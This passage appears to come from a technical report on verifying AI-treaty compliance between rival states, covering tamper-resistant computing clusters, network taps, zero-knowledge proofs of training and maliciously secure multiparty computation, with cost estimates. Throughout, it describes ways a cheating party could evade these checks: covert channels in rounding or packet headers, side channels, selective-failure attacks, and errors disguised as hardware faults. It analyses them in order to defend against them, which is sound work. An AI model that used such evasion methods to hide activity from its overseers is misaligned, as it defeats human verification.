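### Computers that neither side trusts alone

The isolated computers process A's secrets and determine whether A has complied, so both states have a reason to tamper with them. Cankaya advises against building a processor that both would trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip just by changing the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

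The states use at least three small clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. The clusters have different hardware and software, receive the same inputs and must all agree before a verdict is released. If B rigs its cluster to leak one of A's weights, that cluster's output won't match the others. If A rigs its cluster to hide a violation, the disagreement prompts an investigation. The design doesn't require an honest majority, because one honest cluster is enough to block a false verdict. However, any cluster can also block a true one, much as in security with abort.

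Even a state's own AI chips may be too complex to secure against every attack. Cankaya's design therefore splits each cluster into a fast machine, which may be compromised, and a small, simple one that supervises it. The fast machine gets the request but not the answer that the inspected state claims the model gave. Without that answer it can't fake a match, so it has to do the computation.

The re-run has to reproduce the original exactly. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A must therefore record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among the chips and how many requests they processed together. If the check allowed small differences, A could hide messages in them.

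B could also use disagreements for a selective failure attack by having its cluster give a wrong verdict whenever a certain bit of A's data is 1. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults each side will tolerate.

But some faults will be accidental, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If A can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, it has less to fear from getting caught. If B treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement won't last. Cankaya says the states need an agreed procedure for telling malfunctions from violations, but doesn't provide one.

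### Traffic that bypasses the tap

All of this assumes that A can communicate with the monitored servers only through the tapped cable. If A connected one hidden cable, it could send out the results of a secret project undetected, and all the hashes would still match. To prevent this, the states would need guards, cameras, and regular inspections of the cabling. Cankaya leaves the secure installation of the system for later work.

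A may not need a cable to get data out, because servers leak signals through radio waves and power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At one kilobit per second, one terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leave the building. The same channel could carry about 20 words per second, so A could still consult a forbidden model in secret but couldn't serve thousands of users with it.

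A could also hide messages in the permitted traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a gateway to prevent this, building on the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues. Every packet of internet traffic has a header, and some of its fields normally contain random numbers, which A could replace with a coded message. The two states use a coin-flip protocol to generate new random values together, and the gateway overwrites the original values with these. The new values must be random because hackers could hijack the connections if they were predictable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

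A tap at the edge of a data centre makes it hard to get the results of secret work out, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. State A could perhaps train a forbidden model, leave it on the disks and collect it when the treaty ended. Cankaya's draft includes an optional check that would help detect this. State B fills the machines' memory and disks with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. If A has kept something else there, some of B's data will be missing. Filling the memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

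### Proving a training run without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs are designed for provers who may lie. They could replace the isolated computers, and Cankaya treats them as the backup plan. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that speed, 100 GPUs would take about seven hours to complete 3,000 checks.

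Training is much harder to prove. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the natural starting point is fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a large, fixed base model. Proving the training of the base model has seemed out of reach. Baker and colleagues report an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could avoid most of this cost. It uses *Merkle roots*. A Merkle root is a single hash that represents a large collection, and A can later reveal one item and prove that it belonged to the collection. The procedure has six steps:

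1. Before training, A publishes a hash that fixes the training specification, the data and the starting weights without revealing them.
2. B picks some of the training examples at random. A runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During training, A's chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A publishes them in a chain, so it can't change or reorder them later.
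4. A network tap hashes the traffic between A's servers.
5. When training ends, B signs the last link of the chain and reveals a secret number, which determines which steps and values A has to prove. B committed to this number before training began.
6. A re-runs the chosen steps from stored weights. It proves that the chosen values match the published roots and follow from the specified arithmetic. If a value travelled between servers, A also proves that it matches the tap's record.

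The order of the fifth step protects both sides. If A knew the number earlier, it could limit its cheating to steps that B wouldn't check. If B hadn't committed to the number, it could choose one after seeing A's published record.

The proofs check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform, whereas earlier systems converted the computation to simpler arithmetic. Unlike most of the private inference protocols, they also hide the model's architecture, except for the number of layers and the approximate size.

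### Why the proof needs a tap

Suppose the treaty allows a training run of a certain size and state A wants one ten times as large. A trains the large model in secret and also prepares a flawless record of a smaller run. The proofs are valid, because every value in the record follows from the one before, but they cover only the smaller run.

The proofs can't rule this out by themselves because A produces all the commitments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add the tap to give B independent evidence as well. A's servers exchange data at every training step, so if A trains for more steps than it declares, B can tell just by counting that the tap recorded more exchanges than the published chain has links.

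If A keeps to the declared number of steps but uses more data, random checks will expose it. Suppose A trains on *α* times as much data as it declared. Each check of a random step then has a 1/*α* chance of landing on declared data, so *Q* checks catch A with probability

1 − *α*⁻*Q*

where *Q* is an exponent. Seven checks give B a 99% chance of catching a doubling of the data. Two are enough for a tenfold increase, but B needs 49 if A adds only 10%.

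Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two kinds of tap. B owns the first kind and installs it on the cables between servers. The second is a programmable network card in A's server that does the hashing and attests to its own software. The cards would work with existing equipment, so a company could adopt them sooner. But as with an enclave in A's building, A could forge the record if it extracted a card's key. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the cards more vulnerable to attacks on their software or supply chain, and say that a system meant to withstand well-resourced adversaries needs taps owned by the auditor. Two rival states therefore could not rely on the cards.

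Even the stronger version depends on a tap in A's data centre. The security analysis does not cover what happens if A takes over the tap or if the tap secretly works in A's favour. In either case, B would have only A's own commitments to rely on. Building an open, formally verified tap that can hash 400 gigabits per second is one of the paper's unsolved problems.

Neither kind of tap captures the traffic between chips inside the same server, so when A splits a layer's calculations among those chips, B has no independent record of what they exchange. The paper suggests that the chips might record this traffic in a protected environment, but B would then have to trust the chips' security features again.

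### What the estimates rest on

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design, which nobody has built, would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specialised chips. They measured the largest part of the added cost, which comes from making training exactly repeatable, and calculated most of the rest. Exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on the length of the text.

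Most of the improvement on the 500,000-fold estimate comes from proving less. A trains on ordinary chips, and the proofs cover only a sample of the results. Even with sampling, proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so proving every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 80 years. The paper therefore suggests proving only ten full steps, along with thousands of much smaller checks, for about $326,000.

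Small violations are hard to catch by sampling. If A corrupts 1% of the steps and B samples 1,000, the chance that B misses them all is about 0.004%. But if A corrupts a single step out of 100,000, B has only a 1% chance of sampling it. One extra step hardly matters for a limit on computing power, but it could matter if the treaty bans certain training data.

The design also doesn't yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only part of the network for each token
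- reinforcement learning, which developers use after the initial training to improve skills such as reasoning
- training spread over several data centres.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the first two are increasingly important for the most capable models, so a treaty relying on the current design would miss much of how states are likely to build those models. They present all three as extensions that would not require a new design.

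A more basic uncertainty concerns backpropagation, the step in training that works out how to change each weight. According to the paper, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in the chips' own arithmetic for a full language model. The first goal is to do so for a model with just one million parameters, and the paper says that failing would mean redesigning the protocol. Hardware errors also create an opening for cheating, because a run of the size considered here would probably suffer 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and A could try to disguise its cheating as more of them.

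### Chips that nobody declared

Taps and proofs cover only the chips that B knows about. If A trains a forbidden model in a secret data centre, its declared data centres can still pass every check. Cankaya and colleagues say that undeclared chips are outside the scope of their gateway.

Scher and Thiergart propose looking for chips rather than data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved. Chips could also report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world, with the delay showing how far the chip is from each server. But a cheating state could fake a chip's location if it extracted the chip's secret key. Baker and colleagues suggest following a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction.

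This is easiest for chips that don't exist yet. For chips A already has, the first count would probably start with A's declaration, which inspectors could check only at the sites they knew about. If A left out a data centre, B would have to find it through purchase records, spies or whistleblowers.

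## How is a protocol made secure against malicious parties?

Network taps and protected chips help State B only if it can trust a device inside State A's data centre. A maliciously secure protocol needs no such device, because each state runs its part on its own computers with its own software. The protocol uses mathematical methods to detect or block any departure from its instructions.

### A proof with every message

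Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's 1987 paper contained a general recipe for turning a semi-honest protocol into a maliciously secure one. Cryptographers call it the GMW compiler. In the version that Evans and colleagues present, A and B would proceed as follows:

1. Each state commits to its input and to a random string. The commitment hides both but stops the state from changing them later.
2. Each state sends the other a second random string. From then on, each state must take its random numbers from the combination of the string it committed to and the string it received.
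3. The states run the semi-honest protocol. With every message, the sender gives a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows from its committed input, its combined random string and the messages so far.
4. If a proof fails, the other state stops.

A can then no longer send 60 as its share of the score. Its commitments and the earlier messages fix its share at 80, so no valid proof exists for 60.

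The second step blocks a cheat that involves no forged message. In the basic oblivious transfer, B could read both of A's bits by picking two numbers itself, scrambling them and putting the results in the two slots. Under the compiler, the value in the unwanted slot must come directly from the combined random string. B can't control that string, because A adds its part after B has committed to its own.

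Few people use the compiler as written. The states need a proof for every message, and each proof has to express the protocol's own calculations, including any encryption, as a circuit. Evans and colleagues write that the resulting protocol is generally too inefficient for practical use.

Later compilers treat the semi-honest protocol as a *black box*, running it without proving anything about its inner workings. *Round-Optimal Black-Box Protocol Compilers* (Ishai, Khurana and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 2008 design that uses imaginary servers. Two states can't form an honest majority by themselves, so they divide the computation among, say, 100 of these servers, using a protocol that stays secure if a certain fraction of them cheat. The states simulate each server with a separate semi-honest run. Each state also secretly receives the other's inputs and random numbers for a few of these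 runs and checks them. If one state cheats in many runs, the other will almost certainly notice, and if it cheats in only a few, the servers' protocol tolerates it.

### Tags on the shares

For arithmetic, tags are usually a more practical defence than proofs. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) introduced the protocol now known as SPDZ, which puts a tag called a message authentication code on every shared value.

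The states hold shares of a secret key that neither knows. The tag on a value is the key multiplied by that value, and the states hold shares of the tag too. In the running example, let the key be 7, with A holding 30 and B holding 78 (30 + 78 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101). The score 37 then has the tag 7 × 37 = 259, which is 57 modulo 101. A's share of the tag is 90 and B's is 68.

If A lowers the score by 20, it also has to lower the tag by 7 × 20 = 140, which is the same as adding 62 modulo 101. But A doesn't know the key. If the key were 8, A would have to add 42 instead. Each of the 101 possible keys requires a different correction, so A's guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

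The states can check the tag without revealing the key:

1. Both announce their shares of the score. A says 60 instead of 80, so the announced score is 17.
2. Each state multiplies 17 by its share of the key and subtracts its share of the tag. A gets 30 × 17 − 90 = 420, which leaves 16. B gets 78 × 17 − 68 = 1,258, which leaves 46.
3. Both commit to these numbers and then reveal them. For a correct score they would add up to 0 modulo 101. Here they add up to 62, so B rejects the score.

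With the true score of 37, the two numbers would have been 10 and 91. To get 17 accepted, A would have had to commit to 55. The commitments are essential because if B announced 46 first, A could answer 55.

The tags also protect intermediate values in the computation. When the states add two shared values, they also add the shares of the tags, which gives the correct tag for the sum. If A subtracts 40 from a neuron to silence it, or B adds 10 before a ReLU to read a weight, the value no longer matches its tag.

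In the original 2012 protocol, the states have to reveal the key to check a tag, and a state that knows the key can forge other tags. Damgård and colleagues therefore postpone the check until just before the final result. The states draw random numbers only after opening the values. They multiply each opened value by a random number, add up the results and commit to their shares of the total's tag. They reveal the key and check the total only after making these commitments. Without the random numbers, A could add 20 to one value and subtract 20 from another, and the errors would cancel.

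A chance of 1 in 101 would be too high for a serious inspection, but real protocols use much larger numbers. The chance of guessing a correction modulo a 64-bit prime is about 1 in 10¹⁹. The design in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* puts three independent tags on every value, modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, which keeps the chance of a successful forgery to about 2⁻¹⁴⁸ over up to four billion batches of checks.

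A state can't improve these odds with more computing power, even if it has huge data centres, because every possible key is equally consistent with what it has seen. But this protection covers only the tags, and the random material that the states prepare beforehand may still depend on encryption that somebody could break.

### Multiplication and the wrong triple

Each state can update its share of a tag by itself when the states add two values, but not when they multiply them. Computing the tag on a product, like computing the product itself, requires multiplying one state's secret numbers by the other's.

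To multiply two secret values *x* and *y*, the states can use a *Beaver triple*, a set of shared random numbers *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab* that a trusted dealer supplies in some private inference protocols. Once the states have revealed *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, the rest of the calculation uses only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so they can compute the tag for the result as well. They need a fresh triple for each multiplication, because using *a* to hide two different values would reveal the difference between them.

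A valid tag shows that nobody has changed a number since it was tagged, but not that the number was correct when it was tagged. Let *a* be 3 and *b* be 5, and suppose A makes *c* 16 instead of 15 while the states are preparing the triple. The number 16 then gets a valid tag, 7 × 16 = 112, which leaves 11. Every product calculated with the triple will be 1 too high, but every tag check will pass. A can also choose a larger error, so it can again add numbers of its choice to the hidden values, as in the attacks that Genkin and colleagues analysed.

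Damgård and colleagues therefore check each triple by "sacrificing" a second one:

1. The states take another triple, *f*, *g* and *h*, in which *h* should equal *fg*. Let these be 2, 4 and 8.
2. They draw a random number *t* together, say 10. Both triples are already fixed.
3. They reveal ρ = *ta* − *f*, which is 28, and σ = *b* − *g*, which is 1.
4. They calculate and reveal *tc* − *h* − σ*f* − ρ*g* − σρ.

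If both triples are correct, the result is 0. With the false *c* of 16, it is 160 − 8 − 2 − 112 − 28 = 10, so the states stop.

If *c* is wrong by Δ and *h* is wrong by Δ′, the result is *t*Δ − Δ′. A could try to hide its error in *c* by also corrupting *h*, but it would have to guess *t* in advance, again with a chance of 1 in 101. The states throw away the second triple because the check has revealed how its numbers relate to those of the first.

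### Who could be the dealer?

A trusted dealer makes this much easier. Damgård and colleagues point out that the dealer doesn't need to know the inputs or even the function being computed, so it could hand out the triples and leave before the inspection began.

But a bribed dealer can expose the secrets, just as it can in private inference. If the dealer also makes the tags, it knows the key and could tell A to add 62. A could therefore bribe the dealer to read B's questions and falsify the score, and B could bribe it to read A's weights.

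Two rivals would probably struggle to find a dealer they both trust. A company is subject to the laws of the country it operates in, and either rival could try to recruit a neutral state. An international organisation might have fewer interests of its own, but it would have to protect its computers from both sides' intelligence services. The 2026 hardware design puts the dealer into a protected module on each party's computer. According to the paper, this "relocates trust to the modules rather than removing it", and the analysis excludes physical attacks. The modules also have access to the inputs, so A might learn B's questions by breaking into the module in its own building.

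*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses an outside helper that knows the random mask on every value in the computation. The computing parties may be malicious, but the helper must follow the protocol and collude with nobody. Relying on this helper makes the protocol faster. It also ensures that either everyone gets the result or nobody does, because the helper withholds the last masks until the checks have passed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company providing the inference service could be the helper if it had no data of its own in the computation. In an inspection, state A would provide the service, but it would not meet this condition because its weights are the most valuable input.

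The two states can instead produce the triples themselves. In the method of Damgård and colleagues, the parties encrypt random numbers, multiply them in encrypted form and decrypt the product jointly, so that each party gets only a share of it. A cheating party can add a known error during the decryption, so the triples need checking. The method also assumes that the parties already hold shares of a decryption key, so two rivals would need another secure procedure to create that key.

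Preparing a triple this way took about 13 milliseconds in the 2012 tests, compared with 0.05 milliseconds for the multiplication that used it. But the states could prepare the triples months ahead, before B had written its questions. For rivals, this seems better than looking for a dealer.

### Checking the garbled circuits

Tags on large numbers suit the linear layers of a neural network, while garbled circuits are better for comparisons, such as the one in ReLU, but need many gates for multiplication. *Preprocessing Based Verification of Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Laud, Pankova and Jagomägis, 2017) cites a figure of about 1,700 gates for multiplying two 32-bit numbers, not counting XOR gates, which add almost no overhead.

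The standard defence against a circuit for the wrong function is *cut-and-choose*. A builds many copies of the circuit, and B opens some of them to check them and accepts the majority result of the rest. A single bad copy will often escape inspection, but the others outvote it. To falsify the score, A needs all the opened copies to be good and most of the unopened ones to be bad. According to Evans and colleagues, B's best choice is to open 60% of the copies. About 125 copies are then enough to reduce A's chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

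Even if the circuits are correct, A could cheat by entering different weights into different copies. To catch this, one version of the protocol makes A commit to its inputs before B chooses a random hash function. The circuits then compute the hash of A's input along with the score, and copies with different inputs will almost certainly produce different hashes.

B also needs protection against selective failure, in which A supplies a useless key for one value of a bit and learns the bit from whether B stops. B can replace each bit of its questions with, say, 40 random bits whose XOR equals the real bit. If A supplies a useless key for one of these, B stops half the time, whatever the real bit is. A learns something about the real bit only if it guesses all 40 random bits correctly.

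A 2013 improvement reduces the number of circuit copies from about 125 to 40, but it would be awkward to put in a treaty. If the evaluated circuits disagree, B holds contradictory output keys, which it would never get from honestly built circuits. B can enter these keys into a second secure computation, which reveals A's whole input to B so that B can calculate the correct score. A doesn't find out whether this has happened.

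In an inspection, A's whole input is its model. The risk of losing it would strongly deter A from cheating, but A might also lose it through a bug in its own software. Another problem is that the second computation is supposed to be small, but its size depends on the size of A's input, which could be billions of weights. If B built the circuits instead, B would risk revealing only its questions.

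*Authenticated garbling*, introduced in 2017, needs only one circuit. Each gate has a table of four encrypted rows, one for each combination of two input bits. The builder ordinarily knows which row belongs to which combination, but here the states use tagged shares and triples of single bits to shuffle the rows according to secret bits that neither state knows. If A spoils a row, B may come across it and stop, but A learns nothing from this because A doesn't know which combination the row stood for. Each row also contains a tagged share of a bit that B should see, so B will notice if A changes the result of a gate.

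*Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead Under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues) reduced the one-way communication for each AND gate to 2κ + 5 bits, where κ is the key length. That is only five bits more than the two encrypted entries in a standard semi-honest gate.

### Evidence that other states can check

Cut-and-choose also has a version for covert adversaries that takes less computation. A builds, for example, ten circuits, and B opens nine and evaluates the last one. If A makes one circuit false, B has a 10% chance of missing it. A may then get any score it likes or learn all of B's questions, but if B catches A, A learns nothing about the questions.

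A 90% risk of being caught would probably deter a state that wanted to keep the agreement. But if B announced that it had caught A cheating, A could deny it, and B might have to reveal its questions to prove it. SPDZ has a similar weakness. Damgård and colleagues say their protocol stops when it detects cheating but does not identify the cheater. With two parties, an honest B knows that A cheated, but other states have only B's word for it.

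*Publicly verifiable covert security* solves this problem. A signs all its messages, and B chooses which circuits to open through a special oblivious transfer that delivers signed messages. Since A doesn't know which circuits B has chosen, it can't quit when B is about to catch it. If B finds a false circuit, it can publish a certificate of cheating that anybody can check and that reveals nothing about B's questions. B can't forge a certificate against an honest A.

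Evans and colleagues describe two government agencies that compute on classified data. If one of them cheats, perhaps because of an insider, outsiders can't normally tell which agency is to blame, but the certificate clears the honest one. Two states under a treaty are in a similar position, and a certificate might be more useful to B than a further reduction in A's chance of cheating successfully.

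### Running the protocol twice

*Dual execution* gives up a little secrecy to save a lot of work. Mohassel and Franklin proposed it in 2006, and Huang, Katz and Evans, in *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols*, implemented it and proved what it guarantees. The procedure has three steps:

1. A builds a garbled circuit and B evaluates it.
2. The states swap roles, so B builds a circuit and A evaluates it.
3. They compare the two results with an equality test that is secure against malicious parties. If the results match, both states accept the score.

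The oblivious transfers also have to be maliciously secure, but the rest is an ordinary semi-honest protocol. The equality test adds little overhead because its size depends only on the length of the score, not on the size of the model.

B can rely on the score because it built one of the circuits itself. When A evaluates that circuit, it can decrypt only what it receives, so it gets the output keys for the true score, 37. If A's own circuit gives B a score of 17, the test fails because A has no keys for 17.

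A can still learn something from the test by building a circuit that gives the true score if B's questions meet some condition and a false score otherwise. A then learns whether the condition holds by seeing whether the test passes. Huang and colleagues proved that a cheat can learn at most this one extra bit, but can choose which bit it is. Their definition even allows a party to learn it without risk of getting caught.

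*Going Beyond Dual Execution* (Hazay, shelat and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) estimates that this approach needs only about twice the resources of semi-honest security, and extends it to more than two parties.

At first, this trade-off seems good for a treaty. B gets a true score, which is what it needs most. If each run leaks one bit, B would need 56 billion runs to steal a model with seven billion 8-bit weights.

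However, a single bit can reveal some secrets. B could ask whether the first thousand weights of A's model match those of a model stolen from B. A could ask whether B's questions include one that A's spies have obtained. If B used the same test in 20 inspections, A could in principle identify it among a million candidates (2²⁰), although B would notice the failed equality tests. B would therefore have to write new questions for each inspection.

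*Richer Efficiency/Security Trade-offs in 2PC* (Kolesnikov, Mohassel and colleagues, 2015) offers two ways to reduce the leak. The first lets a cheating state test only whether a set of conditions all hold, where each condition concerns the inputs of a single gate. This probably wouldn't stop A from testing a guess at a complete question, since such a guess is a list of conditions on single bits. The second seems more useful for a treaty. It reduces the probability of any leak to 2⁻ˢ if each state builds *s* circuits. With ten circuits each, that is less than one in a thousand.

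### What a neutral third state would have to be trusted with

Overhead still limits the use of MPC, especially in the malicious setting, according to De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025). This makes an honest majority attractive, because honest parties can then detect cheating by comparing what they have received.

Suppose a neutral state, C, joins A and B. In a three-party version of Yao's protocol, A and C each build the same garbled circuit from the same random numbers and send it to B. If only one of the three states is corrupt, at least one of the builders is honest, so B only has to check that the two circuits are identical. This comparison replaces the 125 copies. The states don't need oblivious transfer either, because B can split its questions into two shares and give one to each builder.

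Laud and colleagues rely on an honest majority to strengthen Sharemind, the three-server system used in the satellite project ShareSat, against malicious parties. Their method resembles the GMW compiler, but each server waits until after the run to prove that it followed the protocol. The other two servers hold shares of that server's data and use them to repeat its calculations.

This also requires multiplication triples, but they protect only the prover's secrets, so the prover can know them and generate them itself, as long as the others check that they are correct. In SPDZ, nobody may know the triples, which is why they are so slow to generate. Laud and colleagues report that a 32-bit multiplication took 15 microseconds, about a hundredth of the times reported for earlier systems. Their method also identifies which party cheated.

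In the three-party version of Yao's protocol, C can't read any secrets or falsify the score on its own. But if C secretly worked with A, the two could build identical false circuits, and B would find nothing wrong when comparing them. They could also read B's questions by combining their shares. If C worked with B, B could read A's weights, because C knows what every key in the circuit means. A's hackers could also steal the shares from C's computers without C's government taking part.

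C needs to be trusted less as a third computing party than as the helper in the design by Wang and colleagues. The helper must follow the protocol and not collude, while a third computing party can deviate in any way without damaging the result, as long as it acts alone.

The states could also invite three neutral countries instead of one. A would then have to recruit two of them to break the honest majority among the five parties. But the method of Laud and colleagues works best with few parties, and the resources it needs grow with the cube of the number of parties.

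### Optimisations that the proof does not cover

Engineers usually try to make a protocol faster when they implement it, and a small change can remove its protection. Computers calculate most naturally modulo a power of two, such as 2⁶⁴, so engineers may want to use one instead of a prime modulus. Wang and colleagues warn that switching directly lets a cheat change data undetected with probability 1/2.

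If A adds 2⁶³ to a value, which turns a positive number into a negative one, the tag has to change by the key times 2⁶³. Modulo 2⁶⁴, this change is 0 if the key is even and 2⁶³ if it is odd, so A only has to guess whether the key is even. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating with extra bits. With 64 extra bits, the chance of undetected tampering is at most 2⁻⁵⁷.

A less obvious example is the leak that Fang and colleagues found in the combination of SIMC with reusable garbled circuits. It comes from a trick called point-and-permute. Each output key in SIMC's circuits includes a bit that indicates which ciphertext the client should open. A random rearrangement of the ciphertexts hides how this bit relates to the real value. The trick is safe if the client uses each circuit once. A reusable circuit keeps the same keys for every input, so the client may be able to work out the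 relation by comparing runs. Some other optimisations remove the bit altogether, so the client may open the wrong ciphertext and get a wrong result.

Fang and colleagues present these as possible incompatibilities, and they have an interest in promoting their rival system, CRISP. They do not claim that SIMC's security proof is wrong. The proof covers the basic protocol but not a version with reusable circuits. For an inspection, A and B would therefore need a proof for the exact version they planned to run, and a new proof each time either side wanted to speed it up.

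## What does malicious security cost in time and communication?

Secure computation is slow, so states would want to speed up these protocols. Most of the slowness comes from hiding the data, which a semi-honest protocol also has to do. Protecting against a cheating party multiplies the time again, by roughly two to five if a trusted dealer prepares the random material and by far more if the two states have to prepare it themselves.

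### From plain computation to semi-honest MPC

The usual test case is BERT-Base, a language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) puts processing 128 tokens (about 100 words) at roughly 22 billion arithmetic operations. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations a second, which is modest by current standards, would need about 2 milliseconds for this.

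Huang and colleagues also ran the model under two semi-honest two-party protocols, estimating the network time from the number and size of the messages. On a local network that carries 1 gigabyte per second, an optimised version of CrypTen took 9.1 seconds and SIGMA took 24, about 4,000 and 11,000 times as long as plain computation. On a long-distance connection that carries 70 megabytes per second and takes 70 milliseconds for each round trip, the two protocols took 243 and 301 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as plain computation.

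Over long distances, the computers spend much of this time waiting for each other. With a very fast connection of 50 gigabytes per second, the CrypTen version took 5.3 seconds when the computers were close together and 183 seconds when a round trip took 70 milliseconds. The difference is equal to about 2,500 round trips. A chatbot user would have to wait for all of them on every request, but inspectors can process many questions together, so that each message carries numbers from every question. Running 128 texts at once raised the number of texts processed per second 51-fold.

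SIGMA needs fewer round trips because it uses *function secret sharing*. Before the computation starts, a dealer picks a random mask for each comparison and gives each state a key with the mask built in. Suppose the states hold shares of 37 and the mask is 90. They reveal only the sum, which is 26 modulo 101. Each state applies its key to 26 and gets a share of the answer to "is the hidden number positive?", without learning the number or the answer. As with Beaver triples, the states can use each mask only once.

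A neural network makes so many comparisons that the keys become the main burden. On the local network, SIGMA spent only 2.3 of its 24 seconds on the online phase, which starts when the question arrives, and the rest on making and sending keys. Many papers report only the online time and assume enough keys are already in place. Huang and colleagues found that throughput on a small image network over the slow connection dropped from about 6 queries a second to 0.4 once the keys ran out.

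Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages but makes the arithmetic much slower. The same study estimates about 149 seconds for BERT-Base at any network speed.

### When either state may cheat

Gupta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *SHARK*, extended function secret sharing to malicious parties. Their protocol protects each side against the other, as an inspection requires, but a dealer still has to supply the keys, now with message authentication codes. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* estimates the overhead of a protocol of this type:

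| BERT-Base, one text of 128 tokens | Semi-honest | Malicious, with a dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Key material | 17.1 GB | 37.6 GB |
| Time on a local network (1 GB per second) | 18.8 seconds | 43.9 seconds |
| Time over a long distance (70 MB per second) | 296 seconds | 630 seconds |
| Energy | 121 joules | 290 joules |

Every figure roughly doubles. By comparison, the step from plain computation to the semi-honest protocol multiplied the time by more than 8,000.

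The semi-honest column comes from an earlier paper and agrees fairly well with the 24 seconds that Huang and colleagues found for SIGMA at the same network speed on a different GPU. The malicious column comes from a calibrated performance model. The 2.2-fold increase in key material, from 17.1 to 37.6 GB, is an assumption built into that model. If the keys didn't grow, the local-network time would be 22.4 seconds, a fifth more than the semi-honest time. For a protocol like Shark, malicious security could therefore take anywhere from just over one to a little over two times as long as semi-honest security, or longer if the model underestimates the size of the keys.

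The online work itself more than doubles. At 1 gigabyte per second, sending the keys takes 17.1 of the 18.8 seconds in the semi-honest case and 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds in the malicious case. Once the keys have arrived, the semi-honest protocol takes 1.7 seconds and the malicious protocol takes 6.3 seconds, almost four times as long.

Malicious security is slower partly because each state has to calculate with four numbers for every hidden value: its share of the value and its shares of three tags. Each value takes up 32 bytes instead of 8. The calculations also have to use arithmetic modulo a large prime, which is slower on a GPU than the arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴ that semi-honest protocols use. Together these changes raise the time for BERT's linear layers from 0.52 to 2.60 seconds.

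Malicious security also adds delay because the states have to check the numbers they reveal before using them, which takes at least one more exchange each time. This nearly doubles the number of round trips. The extra exchanges hardly matter on a local network, but when each round trip takes 70 milliseconds, they can take longer than all the arithmetic.

The paper's design, VIGOR-DFA, avoids sending keys by having a protected module next to each GPU generate them. On a local network it would take 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as the semi-honest version on the same hardware. The time would rise from 1.42 to 3.83 seconds for BERT-Base, and from 18.0 to 63.1 seconds for the larger LLaMA2-7B. Larger models slow down more because linear layers make up more of their work, and those are the layers the tags slow down. VIGOR-DFA would still be 4.3 to 6.1 times faster than the ordinary semi-honest protocol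 in the table, but two states could have that speed only if they trusted the modules.

An inspection might also manage with one tag instead of three. VIGOR-DFA's three tags allow for four billion batches of checks, and the paper calls a single tag inadequate for that many. But with a single tag, the chance that a false value passes is only about 2⁻⁶⁰ per batch. An inspection may need no more than a million batches, for which the total chance is about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion. Using one tag would reduce the time for BERT-Base from 3.83 to 2.53 seconds.

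Malicious protocols are improving quickly. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a protocol that runs 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than Shark, with 66.7% less communication for BERT-Base. If the dealer's material shrank in the same proportion, the 37.6 GB in the table would become about 12.5 GB, less than the 17.1 GB of the semi-honest protocol. Part of the saving comes from a comparison key half the usual size, which the semi-honest protocol Grotto introduced. A semi-honest system with the same short keys would need less material too, so malicious security still adds overhead.

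Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their framework, *SMASH*, runs up to 18.9 times faster than earlier maliciously secure frameworks, including MP-SPDZ, and uses up to 103 times less communication. These are the best results, and typical gains may be smaller. The main advance is that communication for non-linear steps grows in proportion to the number of parties, whereas in earlier frameworks it grew with the square of that number. This makes little difference for two states, but it could determine whether the computation is practical for ten states verifying a model together.

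### Without a dealer

A and B may not find a dealer they both trust. Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared three protocols that need no dealer by running the same small image network under each. Delphi is semi-honest, MUSE protects the server against a malicious client, and Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol, withstands a malicious party on either side.

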